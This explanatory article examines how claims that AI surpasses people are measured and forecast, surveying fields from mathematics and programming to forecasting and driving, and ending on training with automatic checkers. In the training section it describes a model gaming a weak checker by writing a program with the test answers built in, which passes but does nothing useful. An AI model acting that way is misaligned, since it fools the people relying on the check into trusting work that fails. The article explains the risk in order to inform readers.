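# AI that surpasses people in specific fields: how it is forecast and why it concerns organisations

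## What it means for AI to surpass people in a field

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work which used to need human thought, such as translating a letter, reading a medical scan or proving a theorem. Most of the systems in the news are large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text and can then write, calculate, program and operate other software. The most capable of them, called frontier models, outperform the best human specialists in some fields but do worse than an ordinary professional in others. The boundary between these fields keeps moving, and researchers, forecasters and companies try to predict where it will lie next. This matters to organisations because it affects whom they hire, what they can charge for and which suppliers they come to depend on.

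A forecast that AI will surpass people in a field needs to specify four things: the task, the people AI is compared with (the comparison group), the conditions under which each side works (time, tools and cost), and the measure, which might be average quality, the best of several tries, or reliability. Without these, a claim such as "AI is better than people at reviewing contracts" has no settled meaning. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) makes much the same criticism of the phrase "better than the average human", which leaves open which humans, at which tasks, and with what access and effort.

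### One score, three verdicts

Whether an AI system surpasses people depends on which people it is compared with and the conditions they work under, as an invented example shows. Suppose a company collects twenty supply contracts, and senior lawyers plant five problems in each, such as a missing cap on liability or a renewal date that contradicts another clause. An AI system reviews all twenty and finds 80 of the 100 problems. General commercial lawyers, each working alone for four hours, find 70 on average. A specialist in supply contracts finds 80 in the same time. With two more hours, the specialist and a colleague together find 90.

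With the same score, the AI beats the average lawyer, ties with the specialist and loses to the specialist who has help. A vendor advertising the win and a sceptic citing the loss would both be telling the truth.

Real comparisons have the same ambiguity. Epoch AI's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* describes a 2025 competition in which eight teams, with about forty strong mathematics students and subject experts in total, had four and a half hours to solve 23 very hard problems. An OpenAI model of the time solved 22% of them. The average team solved 19%, but 35% were solved by at least one team. Neither human figure is quite fair. No team had experts in all the advanced subjects, which makes 19% look low, while the 35% figure gives people up to eight attempts at each problem and the model only one. That model is long out of date, but the comparison would be just as ambiguous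 with a newer one.

Changing the time limit alone can reverse whether AI or people score higher on a test. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) recounts an older finding from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. With two hours each, the best AI systems scored about four times as high as human experts, but with 32 hours the humans scored twice as high as the AI. Smaller details of a test can also affect the comparison. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put the same questions about images to 20 AI models and to people under several viewing conditions. Thirteen models beat people who saw each picture for 80 milliseconds and got the question afterwards, but only six beat people who read the question first and then looked for as long as they liked.

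Whether an AI surpasses people also depends on how its success is measured. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports on 32 runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on FrontierMath problems. The model solved 29% in a single attempt, but 46% if a success in any of the 32 attempts counted. The higher figure is relevant for users who can recognise a right answer on sight, and the lower figure for everyone else.

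AIs with the same score can also differ in reliability. In the contract test, an AI that overlooks one problem in every contract scores 80, as does an AI that handles sixteen contracts perfectly and finds nothing in the other four. The company might accept either, but it would need to check their work differently, and with the second AI it would first have to know which four contracts were affected.

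In law, too, one AI system beats people on cost but falls short on accuracy. *Parthenon Law* (2026) requires every material fact, deadline and number in the system's work to survive review, and by that standard the system is still a drafting assistant. It costs $0.81 a matter, against an estimated $4,399 for lawyers. But no lawyers had worked through the same 1,251 matters under controlled conditions, and neither figure includes the cost of reviewing the draft.

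### Benchmarks and human baselines

The contract test is a small benchmark, meaning a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets people compare AI systems with each other or with humans. The lawyers' scores are human baselines, meaning the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks.

Good human baselines are less common than one might expect. Kang and colleagues reviewed the reports that introduced 101 benchmarks for questions about images and found that 52 gave no human baseline and only one mentioned a time limit for the people it tested. These omissions don't prove that the human tests were careless, but readers can't tell from the reports which tests were careful.

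*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes a human baseline for measuring progress toward artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. A large sample of people would do the same tasks as the AI, with the same instructions, answer format and tools, and researchers would report the share of those people the AI outperforms. The sample would represent adults with at least a secondary education. This sample suits a test of general intelligence, but it is nearly useless to a law firm, which needs to know how the AI compares with lawyers.

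Human baselines can also accidentally overstate AI's advantage. Aden Barton of Mercor, a company that supplies experts and data for AI development, gave twelve licensed accountants four month-end closing exercises. They averaged about 37%, while the best models scored at or near 100%. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) explains that the exercises were originally written to defeat AI models and contained compounding traps, so one overlooked number could ruin a score. A junior accountant was expected to get only about 30%. The AI's lead is real, but the 37% average does not measure how well accountants do their jobs.

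Barton had hoped to measure how much AI helps accountants, but the test couldn't show this because the model scored perfectly by itself. This is the practical problem with saturation, the point at which top scores are so close to the maximum that a benchmark no longer shows progress. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) measures saturation with an index, exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models' scores divided by the statistical noise in that gap. The index is close to 1 when the gap is tiny compared with the noise, and falls to about 0.02 when the gap is twice the noise. By this method, nearly half of 60 widely used benchmarks showed saturation.

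An AI can reach human level on a benchmark while the benchmark is still useful for comparing systems. An AI that scores 80 out of 100 on the contract test has passed the average lawyer, but 20 points remain, so the test can still distinguish better systems from worse ones. A benchmark can also stop distinguishing between models before any of them has solved the task, if their scores cluster at a low level.

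A task is verifiable if somebody can check its result quickly and reliably, for instance by running code. Mathematics is the standard example, since software can check many answers automatically, as Epoch AI's *AI in math* points out. Reviewing a real contract is much less verifiable. The invented test hides this because the senior lawyers planted the problems, so they knew the answers. A contract from a supplier has no answer key, and part of a lawyer's skill is judging when there is nothing left to find. Benchmarks tend to favour tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train their models specifically to do well on them. For these reasons, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) warns against inferring job performance from benchmark scores.

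### Winning a test, doing a job, replacing a person

People who discuss AI and work often confuse three claims: that AI outperforms people on a test, that AI does a whole job better than the person who holds it, and that an organisation replaces its people with AI. Evidence for any one of these is weak evidence for the others.

Radiology is the best-known example. Ten years ago the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would do better than them within five years, or perhaps ten. The American College of Radiology lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator. Yet Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* reports that radiologists are in short supply. Besides reading scans, radiologists check findings against the patient's history, decide what is urgent, talk to colleagues and sign the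 report. An ageing population has also raised demand, so the shortage doesn't show that AI had no effect on the work.

The economists Garicano, Li and Wu argue in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle* that labour markets price jobs, not tasks, so what matters is how hard it is to separate a task from the rest of the job. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* applies the idea to accounting. Recording transactions and reconciling ledgers are easy to separate from other work, and the US Bureau of Labor Statistics projects that employment of bookkeeping clerks will fall by 6% over a decade. By contrast, accountants interpret tax law for particular clients, sign audits and carry the legal exposure, and the Bureau projects that their employment will grow by 5%. These projections could be wrong, but replacement does happen where tasks are easy to separate. Online booking took over most of what travel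 agents did, and their employment in the US is more than 60% below its peak.

The three claims need not come true in a fixed order, with replacement last. A company might replace its contract reviewers with an AI that does the job somewhat worse, if the AI is cheap enough and the mistakes are tolerable. Another might keep every reviewer even though an AI outperforms them all, because its insurer requires a human signature.

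### Why strength in one field does not carry over

With people, one ability is a fair guide to another. A lawyer who can interpret a difficult supply contract can almost certainly summarise a lease and notice that a page is missing. Employers rely on this constantly, for example when they judge a candidate by an interview.

The inference is much less reliable for AI, whose ability researchers call "jagged". *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes areas of high competence next to areas of high error, and cites a field experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. A system can therefore be very good on average and still be hard to use, because the user can't tell where it will make mistakes. The contrast is even greater between digital and physical work. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*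 reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

One explanation is that AI lacks some of the abilities that human performance depends on. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) names several, including metacognition (keeping track of one's own thinking), flexibility and common sense. People use these abilities all the time without noticing, so they assume that anyone who does well at a hard task has them. When an AI system does well without them, people's intuitions about what it can do next are wrong.

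How this comes about inside a large model is mostly unknown, since researchers rarely know which intermediate results a task requires or whether the model computes them. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) studies a task small enough to check both. A network has to predict the next in a series of boards of records. To do this well, it needs certain sums from the current board and information carried over from earlier ones. The network learned to compute the sums only unevenly, and this accounted for part of its failures in prediction. The result shows how a system can look competent at a task while handling parts of it unevenly, but this is a toy case, and whether large models fail for the same reason remains open.

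A score of 80 points on supply contracts gives the company with the contract test little evidence of how well the AI would handle leases, and even less of how well it would negotiate. The company would have to test those separately.

### Two definitions of being better at everything

Much of the public debate is about the point at which AI surpasses people in general. Two prominent surveys show that the wording of the definition matters a great deal.

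*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 AI researchers, asking when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Its instructions told respondents to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly polls AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters (people with a proven record of accurate probability forecasts). It uses a different criterion, set out in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

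| | Grace and colleagues | Forecasting Research Institute |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Every task | At least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in every primarily non-physical occupation |
| Comparison group | "Human workers", at no stated level | The professional at the 90th percentile, by 2025 performance |
| Cost | Lower than for people | Up to five times the cost of equivalent human labour |
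| Availability | Feasible | On sale commercially |

An AI on the market that outperforms nearly every professional at desk work, but costs three times as much as they do and can't wire a house, would meet the panel's definition. It would fail the researchers' definition because it costs more than people and can't do every task. Machines that could do everything better and more cheaply than people, but that no company has put on sale, would meet the researchers' definition but not the panel's.

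Forecasts can differ widely even when the terms they use are close in meaning. The researcher survey also asked when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and the typical answer was about 70 years later than for every *task*. Grace and colleagues couldn't fully explain the gap. Some respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or slipped into thinking about when machines would be adopted. The consultancy Forrester has already declared, in *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, that AGI is here, using a definition it had published 13 months earlier.

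Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* that AI should aim for superhuman performance in specialised work rather than general intelligence. They also doubt that human intelligence is truly general. The focus on specific fields suits most organisations, whether or not it is the right goal for research. A hospital or an insurer needs to know what AI can do in the fields it works in, and AI may surpass its staff in several of them long before people agree that AGI has arrived.

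Organisations need to know which fields AI will surpass people in, when, and with what consequences. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three dates: when a capability first exists, when it enters widely used products, and when it shows up in productivity or employment. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could therefore both be right. The consequences also depend partly on choices that capability forecasts don't cover, including those of an organisation's competitors, customers and regulators.

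## Where AI already exceeds people, field by field

At the end of 2026, AI is better than the best people at solving mathematical problems, about as good as professional forecasters at predicting world events, and far worse than almost anyone at housework. The evidence is uneven, because AI and people have done the same tasks under known conditions in some fields, while others have only test scores with no human baseline, including some of the year's most impressive.

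### Mathematics and theoretical computer science

In mid-2025 the best AI systems did mathematics about as well as the world's best secondary-school students. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for that age group. Google's system scored 35 points within the normal limit of four and a half hours, up from 28 a year earlier, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, Stanford HAI's yearly survey of the field.

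AI then improved very quickly on FrontierMath, the problem set that student teams and an OpenAI model both attempted in 2025. Its top level, Tier 4, consists of research-grade problems. The best model solved about 5% of them when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved before. Epoch AI then declared the tier saturated, according to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI (量子位).

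These problems have known answers, though, and a score of 97.6% alone doesn't show how AI compares with people. Open problems allow a more direct comparison between AI and everyone who has tried to solve them.

From the spring of 2026, AI settled several famous open problems in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom list the early cases in *FrontierMath Erdős*. On 20 May OpenAI announced that an AI had disproved the unit distance conjecture, which concerns how often the same distance can occur between points in a plane. On 19 July Levent Alpöge, who works at the AI company Anthropic, presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a question from 1939 about which polynomial formulas have an inverse. He had found the counterexample with the company's model Claude Fable 5, and Fortune (2026) reports that mathematicians had verified it by the next morning.

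The largest batch came on 6 October, when OpenAI published 722 papers that solve or make progress on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given an unreleased model. Almost all the results came from one AI agent working from one prompt, according to a company statement relayed in Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share of the 372 problems that were fully solved at 63%, with special cases solved in another 27%. Only 21% of the results are counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving or disproving general statements. An average result took about three hours of the computing power behind a ChatGPT Pro subscription, which Leech and colleagues price, very roughly, at $100 to $1,000.

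The batch contained few errors. OpenAI withdrew three papers the next day over a sign error, and 14 others needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research at this level. By 10 October, 42% of the results had a complete proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. Some papers also depend on others in the release. One settles whether an algorithm can tell which equations have solutions in fractions, a version of a famous problem posed by David Hilbert, and it relies on two of the other papers.

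Later in October, OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 problem about how sharply waves can focus. Then, on 20 November, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, again found with Claude. The hypothesis is that all the relevant zeros of a function that governs how regularly the prime numbers are spaced lie on a single line. Until October, mathematicians could rule out zeros only in a sliver of the strip around that line. One of OpenAI's October papers ruled out zeros in a quarter of the strip, six weeks before Alpöge announced the full proof.

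The original proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis runs to about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, too long for anyone to check by reading. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, re-ran it on the University of Waterloo's computers. He compiled every file, listed the axioms the theorems depend on, and checked the logic with two independently written programs, and everything passed. On 25 November a team at Anthropic posted a rewritten proof of about 76,000 lines, which passed six checkers. Although the theorem is proved, people do not yet fully understand why it holds. Rubinstein's 265-page guide to the proof still leaves thirteen intermediate statements unproved in ordinary mathematical language.

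#### How far ahead is AI in mathematics?

In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (2026), an analyst who posts as djbinder calls frontier models "superhuman" at solving open problems. The main evidence is a count of solutions to the 100 open problems that papers mention most often. AI, or people with heavy AI assistance, solved 32 of them in six months of 2026, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

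This count is more informative than a list of AI's victories because it compares the rate of solutions in 2026 with the rate mathematicians achieved before AI could help. On any single open problem, AI can only match people or beat them, since people have already failed to solve it. The difference between the two rates is so large that the details of the ranking hardly matter.

AI still fails at most open problems it tries. OpenAI's October model made no publishable progress on more than 90% of the 4,000 it tried. Adamczewski and Bloom ran a stricter test with five models. Bloom, a mathematician, chose 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 open ones on a website devoted to Paul Erdős's questions. The models had to solve them in Lean, without human help, for at most $300 a problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 (3%), and the other four models solved none.

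Adamczewski and Bloom designed the test this way because announced successes leave out a good deal. Drawing mostly on a lecture by the mathematician Terence Tao, they name five gaps:

- Companies announce successes and seldom mention failures, so the success rate is unknown.
- The cost of the attempts often stays secret.
- Mathematicians may have guided the AI.
- Part of a solution may already have been in the literature.
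- Different models rarely attempt the same problems.

In its October release, OpenAI closed some of these gaps by stating how many problems the model had tried and roughly how much computing each result took, but it published the prompts for only ten proofs. The Riemann proof came from a mathematician working with an unreleased model, so it does not show what the model can do alone.

The low score on the Erdős problems also shows how much results depend on the model used. GPT-6 Astra is on sale, but the systems behind the October papers and the Riemann proof were not on sale when they produced their results. The choice of problems and the demand for a complete Lean proof may explain part of the difference. Cost is probably not the main reason, because $300 a problem is within the range Leech and colleagues estimate for the October results. In any case, a company that subscribes to a public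 model shouldn't expect it to perform like the systems in the headlines.

Mathematicians were mostly astonished. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected their responses in the days after the October release. Tim Santens had regarded the result on the Riemann zeros as "complete science fiction". Roman Sauer found that the model had used one of his favourite techniques, and two papers that developed it, to solve two seemingly unrelated problems. His example suggests one way AI gets ahead of specialists, who each know a few techniques very well and can't try all of them on every problem.

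These results have had little practical effect so far. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct applications of the October results. One result is a faster method for the Fourier transform, a calculation that much of modern technology relies on, but the improvement is so slight that he doesn't expect anyone to use it soon. He does expect practical uses once people understand the new ideas or let AI apply them. For most organisations, the results matter mainly as evidence of how quickly AI can go from the level of a good student to surpassing experts.

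### Programming and operating a computer

There is less evidence comparing AI with people in programming than in mathematics. The benchmark SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can repair real faults in open-source software. Stanford HAI rescales its scores so that 100% equals the human baseline. On that scale, the best models rose from about 60% in 2024 to just under 100% in 2025. AI has very likely passed the baseline since then, although this is inferred from the release of much stronger models rather than measured.

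METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, compares them with people more systematically. It has people do the same tasks as the models and rates each task's difficulty by how long the people take. METR (2026) examined Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above the company's earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgement mainly on information from Anthropic and on one test, in which the model has to speed up the training of a small language model. METR was unsure whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research, but thought it unlikely.

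Part of the reason is that AI does worse where success is hard to define. In November METR added longer, more open-ended tasks to its collection. In one, the models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In METR's own update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn that these abilities are also getting harder to measure.

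The best AI model can differ from field to field. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* compares models on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. GPT-6 Astra had the highest overall score, 166, against 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. It set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, below Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small, and the index does not compare models with people.

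Operating a computer, for example by clicking through menus and filling in forms, is a separate skill from programming. OSWorld tests it with real tasks on several operating systems. The best AI score rose from roughly 12% to 66.3% in about a year, within six percentage points of people, according to Stanford HAI's report, which covers data up to March 2026. OpenAI's announcement of its new model, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, at about 40 minutes per task.

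These figures show only that AI was slightly behind people on the first test early in the year and has improved since. They don't show whether AI has overtaken people, because the human score, which works out at about 72%, comes from the first test. OSWorld 2.0 is a different test on which people might score higher or lower, and OpenAI reports no human result for it.

### Finding flaws in software

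GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software through its weaknesses. OpenAI reported this score itself, and its announcement includes no comparison with human security experts. A perfect score shows that the benchmark is saturated, but a good expert might also get everything right, so the result doesn't show whether the model exceeds experts or by how much.

A useful comparison would give AI and experienced security testers the same unfamiliar programs and the same number of hours. It would also have to count false alarms. An AI that reports 200 suspected flaws, of which ten are real, has found more than a tester who reports eight real ones, but somebody has to spend days sorting through the other 190. Cost matters too, because a system slightly worse than an expert but a hundred times cheaper could examine far more software.

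AI is clearly very capable at this work and may well be better than most specialists, though the benchmark score alone can't establish that.

### Unfamiliar puzzles

A common objection to AI's high scores is that the models have seen similar questions in training. The researcher François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests are meant to avoid this by using puzzles that need little prior knowledge and that the system has not met before. In ARC-AGI-2, the system has to work out the rule that turns one pattern into another. ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of simple turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning.

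When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, people could solve every game in it, but frontier models scored below 1%. Within six months the best model scored almost perfectly, though only in one of two test setups.

| Model | Date | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best frontier model at launch | March 2026 | under 1% | no score |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 70.3% | 100% |

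The setups differ in what the model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes as it plays. The adapted setup also keeps its reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains. OpenAI had argued in July that this difference affects scores, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Its older model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game when it could keep its reasoning, while no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past its first level.

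The standard setup treats every company's model alike, which suits a ranking of models. The adapted setup seems fairer for comparing models with people, since human players also remember what they were thinking a minute ago. A business choosing a system would presumably use it with its memory switched on, and would care most about the score from the adapted setup.

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. The median player is an ordinary person who is new to the game, so someone unusually good at such puzzles might still need fewer actions than the model. The model is also expensive to run, at about $19,000 for the 99.9% run.

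Much smaller systems have also improved. ARC Prize holds a yearly competition for programs that run offline on modest hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score on ARC-AGI-2 rose from 24.03% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026, when four teams passed 85%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 87.22 on ARC-AGI-2 and 75.56 on ARC-AGI-3 on the public leaderboards. Frieder compressed a freely available model to fit on a few graphics cards, and he attributes the scores to many small improvements in design and training, none of them decisive. Organisations that can't or won't depend on the largest AI companies can therefore already use much of this ability, although the competition entries rely on years of puzzle-specific engineering and may do nothing else well.

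### Forecasting world events

In forecasting, AI and specialists compete directly by giving probabilities for the same future events, such as the result of an election, so nobody can have seen the answers beforehand. The forecasting platform Metaculus regularly pits teams of AI programs against professional forecasters it chooses for their track record.

In the summer of 2026, ten professionals beat the ten best bots by an average of 0.26 points a question (Wilson, 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*). The gap had been about 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and 1.25 points in the spring of 2026. The summer gap is too small to show that either team was better, because chance alone would produce a gap at least that large more than nine times out of ten if the teams were equally good.

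The test could easily miss a modest difference in either direction, so the teams may not be equal. The individual rankings look better for people, who took the first four places and six of the top ten, though that was down from nine of the top ten in the previous season. The bots also vary in quality. A team of all 274 did 12 points worse than the professionals, so an organisation that picked a bot at random would probably get much poorer forecasts than it could buy from a person.

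Other contests show similar results. In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its ongoing test. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) explains that parity here means a statistical tie. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, but he now thinks they are close. He has an interest in the matter because he works with a company that sells AI forecasts, but the tournament results he cites are public.

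*The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) goes further and says that AI equals or beats the best people on traditional forecasting questions. Judging by the Metaculus figures, "equals" seems right and "beats" seems premature. The paper's more useful point is about conditional questions, which the tournaments don't cover. A company that wants to know whether a party will win an election usually also wants to know how a win would change the chance of a new tax, and whether it should therefore delay an investment. How well AI answers such questions is still an open research problem. The answers are also hard to score, because most of the conditions are never met.

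AI is already much cheaper than human superforecasters. A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, as Alexander notes, while AI can answer far more questions far sooner. For routine questions, AI is the better purchase even if it is only as accurate as the team.

### Exam questions and professional knowledge

According to Stanford HAI's report, AI passed the human baselines some time ago on long-running benchmarks for recognising images, understanding English and answering questions from dozens of academic subjects. More recently, models have reached or approached the human baseline on PhD-level science questions. These comparisons are somewhat imprecise because the tests contain mistakes, and a lead of a few points over people means little when many questions are faulty. A review cited in the report found that between 2% and 42% of the questions in nine popular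 benchmarks were invalid, with the highest share in a set of school arithmetic problems.

In the same report, AI scored 60% to 90% on tests of tax, mortgage processing, corporate finance and legal reasoning. As little as three points separated the top 15 models. Without scores for accountants, lawyers or loan officers on the same questions, it is hard to tell whether AI or people do better. Barton's accounting exercises do have a human baseline, but they contain traps that make the comparison a poor guide to ordinary work.

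AI is still worse than people at some tasks that most children can do. On ClockBench, a test of reading clocks with hands, people were right 90.1% of the time and the best model only 50.1%. Those scores date from early 2026 at the latest, and newer models may do better. The same generation of systems was winning Olympiad medals, and it would have been hard to predict either result from the other.

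Kang and colleagues compared models with people on pictures in general, and most models did better only when people had to be quick. That lead would matter little in a job such as checking photographs of damaged goods, where staff have time to look properly.

### Physical work and driving

People remain far ahead at physical work in places not arranged for machines. The report from Stanford HAI puts robots' success rate at 89.4% on RLBench, a set of handling tasks in a software simulation, far above the 12% mentioned earlier for real household tasks. Real kitchens are harder because, unlike in a simulation, objects may not be where the program expects them, glasses may be wet and drawers may stick. A supplier's demonstration in a tidy laboratory is therefore poor evidence of how a robot would manage in a hotel room or a hospital ward.

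Driving is the main exception among physical tasks, at least in how widely AI is used. According to Stanford HAI, Waymo's driverless cars reached about 450,000 trips a week in five US cities in 2025, and Apollo Go completed 11 million fully driverless rides in China that year. Stanford HAI calls the early safety record promising.

It is harder to say whether these cars drive better than people. They operate mostly in areas with good weather, and remote staff can take over when a car gets stuck. People also drive in snow, on unmarked roads and in places that no company has mapped. A fair comparison would measure the cars' crash rate against that of human drivers on the same streets in the same conditions, and would count the remote staff as part of the system. Even if the cars crashed much less often, this would show only that AI is safer within its service area. That may be enough for a taxi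 company, but a haulier with routes through the mountains would also need to know how safe it is there.

### Sorting the fields into four groups

The table sorts the fields by how AI compares with specialists and by how good the evidence is.

| Group | Field | Comparison group | Main limit of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beyond the best people | Solving open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science | Mathematicians worldwide | Most attempts fail, and the strongest systems are not public |
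| Level with specialists | Forecasting world events | Professional forecasters | Few tests of conditional questions |
| Level with specialists | Programming tasks with a checkable result | Software developers | Human baselines are older than the best models |
| Below professionals | Household work | People doing the same chores | Data run only to March 2026 |
| Below professionals | Designing useful tests of AI | METR's researchers | A single kind of task |
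| Not measured well enough to say | Finding software flaws | None | A perfect score without a human baseline |
| Not measured well enough to say | Unfamiliar puzzle games | The median tested person | No comparison with strong players |
| Not measured well enough to say | Operating a computer | People, on an older test | No human score on the newer test |
| Not measured well enough to say | Tax, finance and law | None, or people working under odd conditions | Tests unlike ordinary work |
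| Not measured well enough to say | Driving | Human drivers | Favourable areas and remote help |

Programming is the hardest field to place. AI has probably overtaken most professionals on short tasks with a clear test of success, which could easily justify putting programming in the top group. On long projects, however, the older evidence from RE-Bench favoured people. Programming's place in the middle group is a compromise between the two, and a firm that only needs small, well-specified programs could reasonably treat AI as better than its staff.

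The last group is made up of fields where AI and people have been compared poorly, and AI's ability varies widely among them. AI beats the typical person at unfamiliar puzzle games by a wide margin, and only how it compares with the best players is unclear. In tax and law, it is unclear how AI compares even with an average professional.

It is difficult to tell whether AI exceeds people at medical diagnosis or persuasion, because the tests leave out much of what matters in practice. A doctor normally examines the patient, orders tests and asks colleagues, but a contest over written case summaries removes most of that. A study of persuasion can measure what people believe just after a conversation, but an advertiser or a political campaign cares about what people do a month later. AI weather models compete mainly with physics-based computer simulations, so outperforming those wouldn't mean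 surpassing people in the sense that matters in mathematics.

The board game Go entered the top group years ago, when the program AlphaGo overtook the best professionals. djbinder points out that Go players can still compete with each other whatever machines can do, whereas a theorem in mathematics needs proving only once, so after AI has proved it, no mathematician can be the first to do so. Most commercial work is more like mathematics in this respect, because a customer whose contract AI has already checked has little reason to pay a slower reader to check it again.

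Any of these placements could be out of date within months, and the low ones are the least certain. The figures for robots and clock-reading come from a report with data up to March 2026. At that time, the best score on ARC-AGI-3 was below 1%, and the Riemann hypothesis was still unsolved.

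## Why some fields are overtaken before others

In 2026 AI proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, yet METR's staff found no use for any of the tests that AI models designed for them. The difference probably comes mostly from how developers train the models. Models learn fastest from work that a computer can check, and a computer can check a proof but not the merit of a research plan. It also matters whether the work is physical and how serious the consequences of a mistake are. Together, these factors allow a rough guess about fields in which nobody has tested AI yet.

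### Learning from a checker

A language model first learns to predict text that people have written. Developers then use reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and error. If a program can score the attempts, they call the method reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *ReSyn* (2026) describes the cycle:

1. The training program picks a question, and the model writes several answers.
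2. A checker made for that question gives each answer 1 if it is correct and 0 if it isn't.
3. The training program adjusts the model so that answers like the successful ones become more likely and answers like the failures less likely.
4. The cycle starts again with another question.

Suppose a model is being trained to write a program that sorts invoices by due date. The model writes sixteen versions, an automatic checker runs each on sample invoices, and four get the order right. Training then makes the model more likely to write programs like those four. Nobody has to explain why they worked or supply a solution to copy. The checker also accepts working methods that no person has thought of, so this training can make a model better at a task than the people whose writing it learned from.

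The method needs some successes to start from. In a common version, group relative policy optimization, the adjustment depends on how far each answer's score is above or below its group's average. If all sixteen programs fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. A model that succeeds once in ten tries has an 81% chance of at least one success in sixteen (1 − 0.9¹⁶), but a model that succeeds once in a thousand tries has a 1.6% chance. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore compares the problem to estimating rare events. The need for early successes may also be one reason AI can be hopeless at a task for years and then improve very quickly.

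Code and proofs suit this method well because a program can check them. Such a program costs almost nothing to run, gives the same answer the same score every time and is hard to sway with an answer that only sounds right, as *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) also lists games, which end in a win or a loss, and factual questions whose answers a program can look up.

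A checker only catches errors in the cases it tests, though. If it tries the invoice program on just three batches, a program with those three answers written into it will pass and be useless for any other batch. Proofs are safer in this respect because Lean checks every step, but somebody still has to make sure the theorem in Lean is the one they meant.

Developers can also spend money to make a task checkable. *UI-Mate* (2026) does this for tasks done on a computer. Each practice task needs a fixed starting state, a finished state and a program that scores 0 on the first and 1 on the second. If the task is to file an expense claim, a program that only looks for a new file would meet both conditions, but it would also accept an empty claim. A second stage therefore tests whether the program matches the task's instruction. Writing such tasks by hand is expensive, so *UI-Mate* automates most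 of the work.

### When there is no answer key

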